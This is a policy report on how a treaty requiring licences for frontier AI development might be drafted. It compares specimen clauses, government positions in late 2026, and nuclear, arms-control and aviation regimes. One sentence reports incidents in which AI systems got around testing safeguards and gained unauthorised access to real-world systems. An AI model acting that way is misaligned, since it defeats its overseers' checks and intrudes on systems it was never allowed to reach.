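# Common minimum standards or national discretion in an AI licensing treaty

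## What an AI licensing treaty would require, and where governments stand

An AI licensing treaty would commit states to requiring a licence for the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026, but many governments have begun to ask for measures that one might contain, such as safety tests before release, reports of serious incidents and outside checks on developers. Drafters would have to decide how much of this to put in the common text and how much to leave to each state.

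The treaty would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. This category changes over time, since a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

### What a licence is

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority grants it to applicants who meet its conditions and can withdraw it. Banks need one to take deposits, and pilots need one to fly.

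Unlike licensing, registration and disclosure rules let a developer go ahead unless somebody finds a separate legal ground to stop it. A registration rule requires the developer to tell the authority that it is training a model and to supply the details on the form. The authority keeps a list but cannot refuse a properly completed entry. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish or hand over information, such as test results, and leaves others to interpret it.

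The difference between registration and licensing matters when there is little evidence about what a model will be able to do. For example, a developer may be unable to say whether its next model will be able to break into computer networks unaided. Registration lets the training go ahead anyway, whereas a licensing authority can withhold permission until the developer produces better evidence. This delays training, and it only works if the authority employs people who can judge the evidence.

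Mandatory testing, which several governments now favour, could be either a disclosure rule or a licensing rule. It amounts to disclosure if a company must run tests but may release the model whatever the results, and it is effectively a licence if an authority must be satisfied with the results before the model is released.

### How a treaty reaches a private developer

Treaties bind states, and the companies that train frontier models are mostly private, so each state has to impose the licensing requirement through national law. After the state signs and ratifies the treaty, its legislature passes a statute that makes unlicensed frontier development an offence, names a regulator and sets penalties. A developer applies to the regulator, which grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. The regulator then carries out inspections, and it can suspend or revoke the licence if the developer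 breaks the conditions.

A developer that trains a model without a licence is therefore answerable to national courts for breaking national law. If a state fails to pass or enforce the licensing statute, it breaches the treaty and is answerable to the other parties. Those parties have no direct power over the developer unless it also does business on their territory. Courts in some countries can apply a treaty directly, but this helps little because a licensing system needs an office, a budget and a scale of fines, which a court cannot supply.

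### Two ways to write the duty

The wording of the treaty determines what national statutes must contain. The two clauses below are examples written for this report and do not come from any negotiating text.

| Specimen clause A: a bare licensing duty | Specimen clause B: a duty to license on minimum criteria |
|---|---|
| "Each Party shall prohibit the development of frontier AI models within its jurisdiction, except under a licence from its competent authority." | "Each Party shall prohibit the development of frontier AI models within its jurisdiction, except under a licence from its competent authority. The authority shall license only applicants that meet at least the criteria in Annex I. A Party may impose stricter or additional criteria." |

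Suppose Annex I, also an invented example, has three requirements. An evaluator independent of the developer must test each model before release. The developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model) to a stated level of security. The developer must also report any serious safety incident to the authority within 72 hours.

Under clause A, a state that wants to attract AI companies could lawfully grant licences based on a two-page form. It could accept the developer's own tests, ask nothing about theft, and let companies leave incidents unreported. It could also write demanding conditions and then waive them for one favoured firm. Under clause B, any of this would breach the treaty, at least on the three subjects in the annex.

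Clause A imposes a minimal obligation. International law obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, and a permission that the authority could never refuse or withdraw is arguably not a licence. But another government would struggle to prove a breach, because clause A sets no standard for judging the national system. Under clause B, it could point to a specific failure, such as a licence-holder without the independent evaluator that the annex requires.

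Even under clause B, states keep a good deal of national discretion, meaning the freedom a treaty leaves each state to set, interpret or waive licensing conditions. Each state chooses its regulator, sets the fees, and judges whether an evaluator is independent. It can also add its own conditions. For example, China's rules on generative AI emphasise that generated content must reflect "socialist core values", as Clingendael (2026) notes in *Trusted AI Partnerships*. Under clause B, China could make that a licence condition without requiring other states to do the same.

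### Four points on a scale

A treaty can also fall between or beyond the two clauses, depending on how far it harmonizes national rules. Harmonization means making the rules alike in content, either fully or only to a shared minimum. The table shows how the wording on one subject, the theft of model weights, might change from one end of this scale to the other. The wordings are again illustrative.

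| Degree of harmonization | Wording on the theft of weights | What each state still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bare duty | None | Whether to require any protection at all |
| General objectives | "Licence-holders shall protect model weights adequately." | What "adequately" means |
| Minimum criteria | "Licence-holders shall protect model weights to at least the level in Annex I." | Whether to go further, and how to check |
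| Full uniformity | "Licence-holders shall protect model weights to the level in Annex I, and Parties shall impose no other security requirement." | How to apply the common rule to a given case |

General objectives seem a sensible compromise and are easier to agree on than numbers, though they may leave states nearly as much discretion as a bare duty to license. Two states can both call their rules adequate while one demands ten times the effort of the other. The objectives do give governments a shared term, such as "adequate", to argue about when they review one another's licensing systems.

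Full uniformity also has advantages, since developers would face the same rules everywhere and no state could use extra conditions to keep foreign models out. But a state that discovered a new danger could not tighten its own rules until the others agreed. That looks like a serious drawback for frontier AI, where a new generation of models can have abilities that nobody had written a test for.

A treaty could allow more national discretion on some subjects than on others. Drafters could require a single form for incident reports so that regulators can compare them, set a minimum standard for security, and let each state decide the size of fines. Aviation and shipping treaties rely largely on common minimum standards, and banking supervisors agreed on common capital ratios without a treaty, but products in all these industries change far more slowly than AI models do.

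### Where governments stand in December 2026

The widest appeal for common rules is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September 2026, with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 when the Dutch government published the call a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

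The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

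The leaders do not yet ask for licensing. They address the testing demand to companies and name no authority that could refuse a release after a bad result. Testing before deployment may also come too late to prevent some of the incidents they cite, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A licence for development would apply earlier. However, common standards and a body to verify them are much of what a treaty modelled on clause B would need. The call is not binding, and Morten Goodwin, one of the experts quoted in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, judged that it has no real power.

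The bigger problem is that, as Stanciuc noted, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. According to Clingendael, the United States and China dominate frontier models and the computing power behind them. Their regulators would therefore probably issue most of the licences a treaty required. More leaders can still sign the call.

#### The United Kingdom

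Britain stayed off the list but has a project of its own. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that British ties with the EU, the United States and China would let the country act as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The G20 is a forum of large economies with a presidency that rotates each year, and Britain takes its turn in 2027. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with four areas that the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

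- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third areas cover the same ground as two entries in the specimen annex. But all four areas are still general objectives, with no deadline for incident reports and no definition of independence. According to the transcript that the committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham presented them to a parliamentary committee as the start of a conversation and did not claim that other states must adopt the British approach. He was more specific on one point, suggesting that the independent experts might work inside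 the AI companies.

More precise text may come soon from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). The target for the compact is the following summit, in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

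#### The United States and China

The United States' stated position is hard to reconcile with an international body that sets AI standards. Before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina at the start of September, a White House official announced that the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that the objection is procedural, because the United States opposed institutions that could write rules without proposing rules it preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue against the US position.

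The G20 ministers ended with a consensus statement whose first theme was "pro-innovation policy frameworks", in the words of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). In it they also warned against overly strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI, as the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. The statement probably settles less than it seems to, because AI standards were another theme, the G20 cannot compel anyone, and the leaders of three members, Australia, Canada and Germany, signed the September call within three weeks.

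The Trump administration does not object to every use of state power over AI models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's latest models offline under export controls, which the company considered unwarranted. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist", as Capacity reported in *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Given this action at home and its resistance to oversight bodies abroad, the administration might find a bare licensing duty easier to accept than an annex that an international body keeps up to date, but this is a guess, and Washington has endorsed neither.

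President Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX" while acknowledging some of the technology's risks. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham credits Trump with the word "guardrails" and proposes a conversation about "global guardrails", but using the same word does not commit Washington to anything.

China's position is less clear. Stan noted that its embassy did not say whether China would attend the ministers' meeting in North Carolina, and China was among the states that had not signed the September call. Clingendael describes the Chinese approach to AI as state-directed, which suggests that licensing itself would not be a major obstacle. But Beijing might still refuse common criteria, or foreign inspectors to check them.

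#### The developers

The heads of three leading AI companies have gone into more detail than most governments. By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent testing before release and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They differ over how much power the US government should hold, and Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, that could block a release.

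## Requiring only that a licence exist

Four existing instruments oblige states to control a dangerous activity and leave much of the detail to national law. They cover private spaceflight, nuclear power plants, arms exports, and materials for weapons of mass destruction. Their record is only an analogy for AI, but it gives some idea of what happens when states must have a licensing system and can largely decide what a licence requires.

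### Four versions of the duty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the closest match to specimen clause A. Article VI, as reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, provides that the activities of non-governmental entities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The article does not define authorization or supervision, or list anything an applicant must prove, so national space licensing laws can differ as widely as governments like. But Article VI also makes states bear "international responsibility" for what their private operators do in space. A government that licenses a careless company may have to answer for the results, which gives it an incentive to be selective that clause A does not provide.

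The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) goes one step beyond a bare duty to require licences. Article 7 obliges each party to set up "a system of licensing" for civil nuclear power plants and to provide for "the prohibition of the operation of a nuclear installation without a licence". National law must also allow for inspections and for suspending or revoking licences. Other articles require a regulator that is separate from bodies promoting nuclear energy, and an "appropriate safety analysis" before a plant first operates. These are general objectives. According to the preamble, the parties committed themselves to safety principles "rather than" detailed standards. The IAEA publishes detailed standards, but they are voluntary.

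The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has a similar mixture. Article 5 obliges each party to have "an effective and transparent national control system" for transfers of conventional arms, and to name the authorities that run it. Articles 6 and 7 forbid some exports and require a risk assessment for others. A state must apply both articles to ammunition and parts, for instance, "prior to authorizing the export", according to the text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2013). But each government makes its own assessment and decides how to organise and staff its licensing office.

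The fourth instrument, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), is a decision that binds every UN member without anyone having to sign. Paragraph 3 obliges all states to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must take "appropriate effective" measures to account for the relevant materials, guard them and control their export. The resolution does not define "appropriate effective", and it has no sanctions or other enforcement mechanism, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* points out.

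States even have some say in which materials the resolution covers. It applies to those in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on "national control lists". APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* objects that the Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of these treaties with a list of materials, and that the "arrangements" are export control groups with limited membership. National lists exist only in countries that already control exports, so the definition gives little help to the countries that most need to start controlling them.

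### What the implementation figures count

By November 2025, 185 states had reported to the 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, and only eight had never done so, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). But a report may describe measures that a state only plans to take, so the figure does not measure how many states have working controls. Only 39 had submitted a voluntary action plan.

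The committee has trouble finding out more. In March 2026 it had only six of its nine experts, and Russia and the United States disagreed over how tightly it should direct them (What's In Blue, *Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Objections have also kept the experts away from outreach events, according to the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. The next comprehensive review of implementation is due by December 2027.

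The Arms Trade Treaty has a worse record, even on formal compliance. It had 118 parties in August 2026. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, counted 70 of the 115 annual reports due on arms imports and exports for 2025, or 61%. Most of the gap between that rate and the 87% now recorded for 2015 is due to late reports, which keep arriving for years. Measured at the first conference after each reporting year, the rate was 72% for 2015 and has stayed between 54% and 64% since. Openness has declined more clearly, with states withholding 8% of their reports for 2015 from the public and 30% of those for 2025.

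More seriously, many parties may not have the control system that Article 5 requires. Wilton Park's *Effective implementation of the ATT* (2026) puts the share without one at just over half. It gives no source, so the figure is only a rough estimate, but if it is even roughly right, dozens of countries have not met the treaty's most basic duty.

### What peer review can and cannot do

The nuclear convention has the most developed way of checking on its members. At least every three years, each party submits a report on how it has carried out its obligations. The other parties send written questions, then meet in groups to discuss the answers and agree on a review of each country. Hibbs (2015) explains in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that when many parties raise the same concern, it suggests the country's safety system needs to change.

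This produces a good deal of scrutiny. Before the April 2026 meeting, the parties asked one another 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered, according to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026). The groups identified 164 challenges for individual countries and made 57 suggestions. Thirteen of the 98 parties filed no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. Inconsistency between the groups is a bigger worry, because they used different evaluation methods and reached different outcomes despite having a checklist.

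The reviewers cannot compel a country to change anything. The debates are confidential, and if parties disagree about what the convention means, its only remedy is for them to consult one another. The review also depends heavily on what a government chooses to report. Japan said in its 2010 report that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster followed in March 2011. Hibbs judges that Japan had not upheld the articles on the independence of the regulator and the siting of plants.

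An AI treaty that copied this procedure would also have a timing problem. Meeting every three years is tolerable for reactors, which run for decades, but several generations of AI models could be released and replaced between two meetings.

### The attempt to add a reactor standard after Fukushima

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and more than 160,000 people fled their homes. Soon afterwards, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. According to Hibbs, China, India and the United States rejected the proposal as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

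Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to Article 18, which deals with the design and construction of plants. The amendment, quoted in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The most contentious part was a second sentence, under which "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out suitable improvements. Even this was an objective rather than a technical standard, so the parties would still have had to agree on what it required of a particular reactor.

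More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted. European regulators had for years made owners keep upgrading old plants, and most European governments supported the amendment. American regulators had relied on cheaper measures and fewer design changes. Hibbs reports that the United States and other countries with older reactors feared having to close plants that were too expensive, or impossible, to upgrade. Companies that sold reactors also lobbied their governments, because their models contained molten fuel in different ways and a new rule might favour a competitor's design.

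Some of the opponents' arguments were about the treaty itself. Diplomats told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that national parliaments would have had to ratify the amendment, which could take many years, and that tougher obligations might have put off countries already reluctant to take a full part in peer review. The concern about delay was reasonable, because the parties to another nuclear convention, on the physical protection of nuclear material, had adopted an amendment in 2005 that was still not in force ten years later.

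In April 2014 two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to call a diplomatic conference on the Swiss proposal. Under the convention's rules, a two-thirds majority could adopt an amendment, which would enter into force once three-quarters of the parties had ratified it. But the working group that prepared the conference thought it should proceed by consensus, which meant any determined opponent could block the amendment. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the group, warned that a divided outcome would create a "two tiered, two speed, two system regime". By then Russia had joined the United States in opposing the amendment. The group concluded that consensus was impossible, and Grossi proposed a declaration instead. The conference adopted it on the day it met, 9 February 2015.

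The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". Its principle on new plants stays close to the Swiss text. For existing plants, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". This added little to the law, because Article 6 of the convention already obliged states to make all reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when they joined, "as a matter of urgency", and to plan to close those that could not be upgraded. The declaration mainly added to the review process, as the parties agreed to report on the new principles and question one another about them.

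Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, gave two different verdicts on the result. He called it "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, but in a statement quoted by Bloomberg he regretted that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". Both are defensible, since the parties had endorsed the Swiss idea but none had taken on a new legal duty. The parties reaffirmed the principles at a later review meeting, and in 2026 they noted that national reports were in line with them, but those reports are again the governments' own accounts.

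### The case for a bare duty

The best argument for a bare duty is that states can agree on it quickly. The IAEA's members called for work on a nuclear safety convention in September 1991 and adopted the text in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. It now has 98 parties, although Iran, which has a nuclear power plant, is not one of them. If dangerous AI models may arrive within a few years, a modest treaty in two or three years could be worth more than a demanding one in ten. The Security Council can act even faster, although Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says that Resolution 1540 "was not easily adopted". The Council could take the same route for AI only if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, used its veto.

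A bare duty also suits countries with different legal systems and ideas about regulation. European and American regulators disagreed about how to make old reactors safer, but both could work under Article 7. This freedom may be particularly useful for AI, since nobody yet knows which tests best predict what a frontier model will do. One state could rely on outside evaluators while another placed government staff inside the companies. But other states will learn from these experiments only if regulators publish comparable results, which a bare duty does not require.

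Finally, supporters can argue that a bare duty gives later standards a legal basis. Once a country has a licensing statute, a regulator and penalties, it can add a new condition without building the system from scratch. This is plausible within a country, but international additions have mostly been voluntary. The 1540 Committee approved a technical guide to export controls in September 2025, 21 years after the resolution, and states may ignore it. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Basic Guide to Establishing a National Control System*, which describes itself as "non-prescriptive". The nuclear parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration. The 1978 seafarer convention is an exception, since states later tightened it with binding standards, but it had an easier amendment procedure. Drafters who plan to strengthen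 a bare duty later should therefore settle the amendment procedure at the outset, before any state has a particular standard to block.

Standards look easier to strengthen later for AI than for nuclear power. Reactors last for decades and are expensive to modify, so every new standard threatens existing investments. Developers replace AI models far more often, so a new licensing condition could apply from the next training run. But the states with the most advanced companies would probably still resist conditions that slowed those companies down, much as the United States, the largest producer of nuclear power, resisted the Swiss amendment.

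### The objection that a state can license everything

Opponents of a duty only to require a licence point out that a state can comply by approving every application. The text of the Outer Space Treaty does little to prevent this beyond making states responsible for their operators. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does more, because approving a plant without any safety analysis would breach Article 19.

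None of the sources on these four instruments documents a government that approves everything as a matter of policy, but they do record more ordinary failures. Many parties to the Arms Trade Treaty apparently never set up a control system. Under Resolution 1540, a country with a very short control list can have a proper licensing office that hardly ever needs to issue a licence. Japan had licensing laws and a regulator, but the regulator lacked the independence the convention required. An outsider who checked only whether the law existed, or whether the government had sent in a report, could easily have missed each of these problems.

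The objection is probably stronger for AI than for nuclear power. A country that licenses an unsafe reactor is likely to suffer first if it fails, whereas a model trained in one country can cause harm anywhere people can access or copy it. An AI company can also move its next training run to another country more easily than a utility can move a power station. A government hoping to attract AI companies would therefore have more to gain from lax licensing and less to lose. A clause making states responsible for what their licence-holders do, like the one in the Outer Space Treaty, would reduce this incentive, as long as somebody could trace the harm to a particular model.

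### Signs that a bare duty is failing

Reporting rates alone are a poor guide, as the 185 reports under Resolution 1540 illustrate. Drafters of an AI treaty would do better to look for these signs, and to require states to supply the information from the start:

- Some parties have no statute, no named regulator, or no staff able to judge an application. This is the easiest failure to detect, and the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that it may be common.
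- A regulator has handled many applications without refusing one, delaying one or adding a condition. This is not proof of laxity, because weak applicants may stay away or improve their plans after informal advice. Inspectors would need to read a sample of the files.
- A country known to host frontier developers issues hardly any licences. Its definition of frontier AI may be so narrow that the companies fall outside it.
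- National reports assert compliance and give no evidence, as Japan's did in 2010, or governments keep a growing share of them secret.
- Developers move their training runs to the country with the fewest conditions, and other governments begin to relax their own rules in response.
- A serious incident reveals a gap in the licensing conditions, and the parties can agree only on voluntary guidance to fill it.

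## Aviation: common minimum standards with a right to depart

Civil aviation combines national licensing with a large body of international criteria. Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), each state licenses its own pilots and certifies its own aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the minimum standards those licences should meet. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it if it tells ICAO how its practice differs. An AI treaty on this model would look roughly like specimen clause B with a right to depart from each criterion.

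### How ICAO makes a standard

The convention itself contains few technical rules. It lists subjects, among them personnel licensing and airworthiness, and leaves the detail to technical annexes, which ICAO can amend far more easily than the main text. There are now 19 annexes. Together with some related procedures, they hold more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, according to ICAO. The international federation of air traffic controllers' associations explains how a new one comes about in IFATCA's *Making SARPs*:

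1. **Proposal.** A state, an international organisation or a body within ICAO identifies a problem and proposes a new standard or a change to an old one.
2. **Expert review.** The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts nominated by states, approves the work and usually hands it to a specialist panel. Once the panel agrees on a text, the commission gives it a preliminary review.
3. **Consultation.** ICAO sends the draft to all member states and to international organisations, which normally have three months to comment. The commission then settles the final wording.
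4. **Vote.** The ICAO Council, which consists of 36 elected states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes.
5. **Disapproval window.** Every member state has three months to register its disapproval. Unless a majority do so, which today means 97 states, the standard takes effect about four months after the vote.
6. **Application.** States normally have another four months before the standard applies. They should notify ICAO of any differences at least one month before that date.

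Article 90 of the convention sets the two-thirds vote and the disapproval window. The procedure is a form of tacit acceptance, in which an amendment binds states unless enough of them object by a deadline. No parliament has to ratify the new standard, whereas the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties. A government that never answers ICAO's letters has in effect consented, although it can still file a difference.

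ICAO puts the usual time from first proposal to adoption at about two years. Going from adoption to application can take less than a year. The Council adopted a revision of the medical rules for pilots on 21 February 2005, and it applied from 24 November, according to the table of amendments in ICAO's *Annex 1 — Personnel Licensing* (2011). The whole process therefore takes closer to three years. ICAO can speed up urgent items, but three years, which is also the interval between nuclear review meetings, would usually be too long for frontier AI.

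### Standards, recommended practices and the right to depart

ICAO makes a standard when it considers uniform application "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flight, and a recommended practice when it considers uniformity only "desirable". States "will conform" to standards and "will endeavour to conform" to recommended practices, according to the definitions in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for its 2013 Assembly. States must notify ICAO only when they depart from standards, although the Assembly urges them to report departures from recommended practices too.

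Even "will conform" is weaker than it sounds. Under Article 37 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944, PacLII text), each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its regulations. Article 38 then lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to adopt different rules. The second ground is very broad, because the state itself decides what is necessary. The article gives ICAO no power to reject a departure and sets no date for it to expire.

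In return, the state must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. (IFATCA describes a later deadline, about seven months after adoption.) The ICAO Council must then inform all other states. A state may therefore depart from a standard, but it breaches the treaty if it does so without giving notice.

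Article 12, which covers the rules for how aircraft fly and manoeuvre, is stricter. Over its own territory, a state must keep its rules in line with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent". Over the high seas, Article 12 makes ICAO's own rules binding, and no state can file a difference, because no state has sovereignty there and two approaching aircraft need to follow the same rule about which one gives way.

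### The age limit for airline pilots

Standard 2.1.10 in Annex 1 bars states from letting their licence holders pilot international commercial flights after their 60th birthday or, if there is more than one pilot, after their 65th. According to an ICAO (2022) Assembly paper, this began as only a recommendation, made in 1963, that captains stop at 60, and became a standard in 1978. The limit of 65, for captains and co-pilots alike, has applied since November 2006.

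Annex 1 sets duties for states, so its age limit applies to pilots only through national rules, which vary. US airline regulations set the limit at 65 and extend it to flights that only reposition an aircraft, which may not count as commercial transport under ICAO's definitions. India allows only one of the pilots on an international flight to be between 60 and 65. Both rules, reported by OPSGROUP, an information service for flight operators, go further than the standard requires.

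New Zealand, by contrast, issues pilot licences that last for the holder's lifetime, as long as the pilot stays competent and medically fit, and its Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits age discrimination in employment. The government therefore filed a difference, which appears in the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Differences to be Notified to ICAO* (2025). The entry quotes the standard, cites the national law and explains the conflict. New Zealand classified the difference as "less protective", a category that also covers standards a state has implemented partly or not at all. The form's other categories are "more exacting" and "different in character".

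Even with the difference filed, a 66-year-old captain from Auckland needs permission to fly abroad. Article 39 requires an endorsement on the licence listing the ways in which the holder falls short of the standard, and Article 40 requires a pilot with that endorsement to get permission from every foreign state whose territory the flight enters. Flights between New Zealand and Australia are usually possible because Australia has filed a difference on the same standard, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's guidance for older pilots. But if the flight plan names a back-up airport in a third country, the airline must also check that country's rules.

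The guidance also acknowledges that the age standard applies over the high seas. Because of its domestic law, however, New Zealand does not apply it in the ocean airspace where it provides air traffic control. Article 12 refers to flight and manoeuvre, so it may not cover a pilot's age. Still, even a rule that states have no right to depart from needs a state willing to enforce it.

It is hard to say how much safety New Zealand gives up. In a presentation on the age limit, ICAO (2025) listed both risk that rises with age and variation between individuals, so judging each pilot's fitness could be a reasonable substitute for a fixed limit. But New Zealand has also filed a difference from the standard that shortens the validity of commercial pilots' medical assessments to six months once they turn 60. The two differences together show that New Zealand relies on medical checks in place of an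 age limit without requiring the more frequent checks that ICAO prescribes for older pilots.

The categories can also mislead. Annex 1 requires applicants for a private pilot licence to fly at least 270 kilometres cross-country, with landings at two aerodromes. Singapore is too small for this, so it issues a licence valid only within Singapore, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2025). New Zealand does not specify the long flight either, but it requires more hours of solo and cross-country flying than ICAO does. It classes its rule as "more exacting", which may be fair but is its own assessment.

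### How well notification works

More than 70 per cent of states "had not established an effective system" for identifying differences from ICAO's standards and notifying ICAO of them, according to the foreword of ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019). The figure is older than the manual. It comes from audits of aviation safety and aviation security that prompted a study ICAO reported to its Assembly in 2013.

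The share of states with an effective system has probably grown, but by how much is uncertain. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, over 60 per cent of audited states now have one, more than double the earlier figure of under 30 per cent. However, the newer figure comes from safety audits alone, and neither source lists the states behind its percentage. ICAO claims only a "slight improvement" on the previous three years.

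An effective system also doesn't guarantee that a state has reported every difference, or that the people who need the information can find it. States must publish their significant differences in a national handbook for pilots and airlines, but 80 per cent of states still have difficulty identifying and publishing them. Some do it thoroughly; Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), for instance, goes through the annexes one by one.

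ICAO's explanations are mostly mundane. In a 2013 paper it cited frequent amendments, ambiguous standards, translation problems and a lack of trained staff. In some cases ICAO also took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable to publish the differences that states had notified, and it suspected that this delay discouraged them from reporting. It has since moved to online filing, which 43 per cent of states used from 2022 to 2024.

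Exemptions are another weak point, because a state can have a national rule that matches the standard and then excuse particular companies from it. In the latest audits, 35 per cent of states had trouble handling exemptions, often because they lacked criteria or did not review the risks. If an AI treaty required states to report only differences in their national rules, a waiver for one favoured developer could go unreported, so drafters should require states to report individual waivers too.

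### Deadlines that states cannot meet

Some departures happen because ICAO sets deadlines that cannot be met worldwide. In 2022 the United States and Thailand complained to the Assembly that some dates "were not achievable from the outset" on a global scale. The examples in the United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* include cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound, electronic personnel licences and equipment that tracks aircraft in distress.

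The tracking rule shows how this can go wrong. New aircraft above 27 tonnes must be able to transmit their position at least once a minute when in distress. ICAO revised the requirement more than once, and several states still granted exemptions that delayed it. *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025), by IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that unrealistic deadlines for this and other equipment had left a large part of the industry, and sometimes most of it, out of compliance, while regulators improvised separate solutions to keep airlines flying. Airlines have an interest in later deadlines, but the American and Thai governments had made much the same complaint.

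These governments suggested that ICAO first issue a difficult requirement as a recommended practice, then make it a standard after more study. They also suggested splitting a large requirement into smaller ones with staggered dates. Both ideas could work for AI. A new test for dangerous capabilities might start as a recommendation while evaluators learned whether it gave reliable results, but it might then remain a recommendation, as the pilot age limit did for 15 years.

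AI developers should find some deadlines easier to meet than airlines do, because software and reporting procedures are easier to change than aircraft. Security deadlines may be harder, because protecting model weights against a capable foreign intelligence service could require new hardware and changes to data centres. A treaty that demanded this within a few months would probably lead to many waivers.

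### What a right to depart would do in an AI treaty

The main attraction of a right to depart is that more states might join. A government reluctant to let an international body write its licensing rules, as the United States appears to be, would risk less if it could decline a particular standard. ICAO's 193 members are some evidence for this. However, the convention also gives members practical benefits, such as recognition of their certificates abroad, and nobody can tell how many would have stayed out without Article 38.

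A right to depart also makes gaps easier to see. Under a bare licensing duty, other governments would have to work out what each licence required from national statutes and vague reports. With a register of differences, they could look this up criterion by criterion, as long as states filled it in honestly and the treaty body published it quickly. A delay of 22 months would make the register almost useless for AI.

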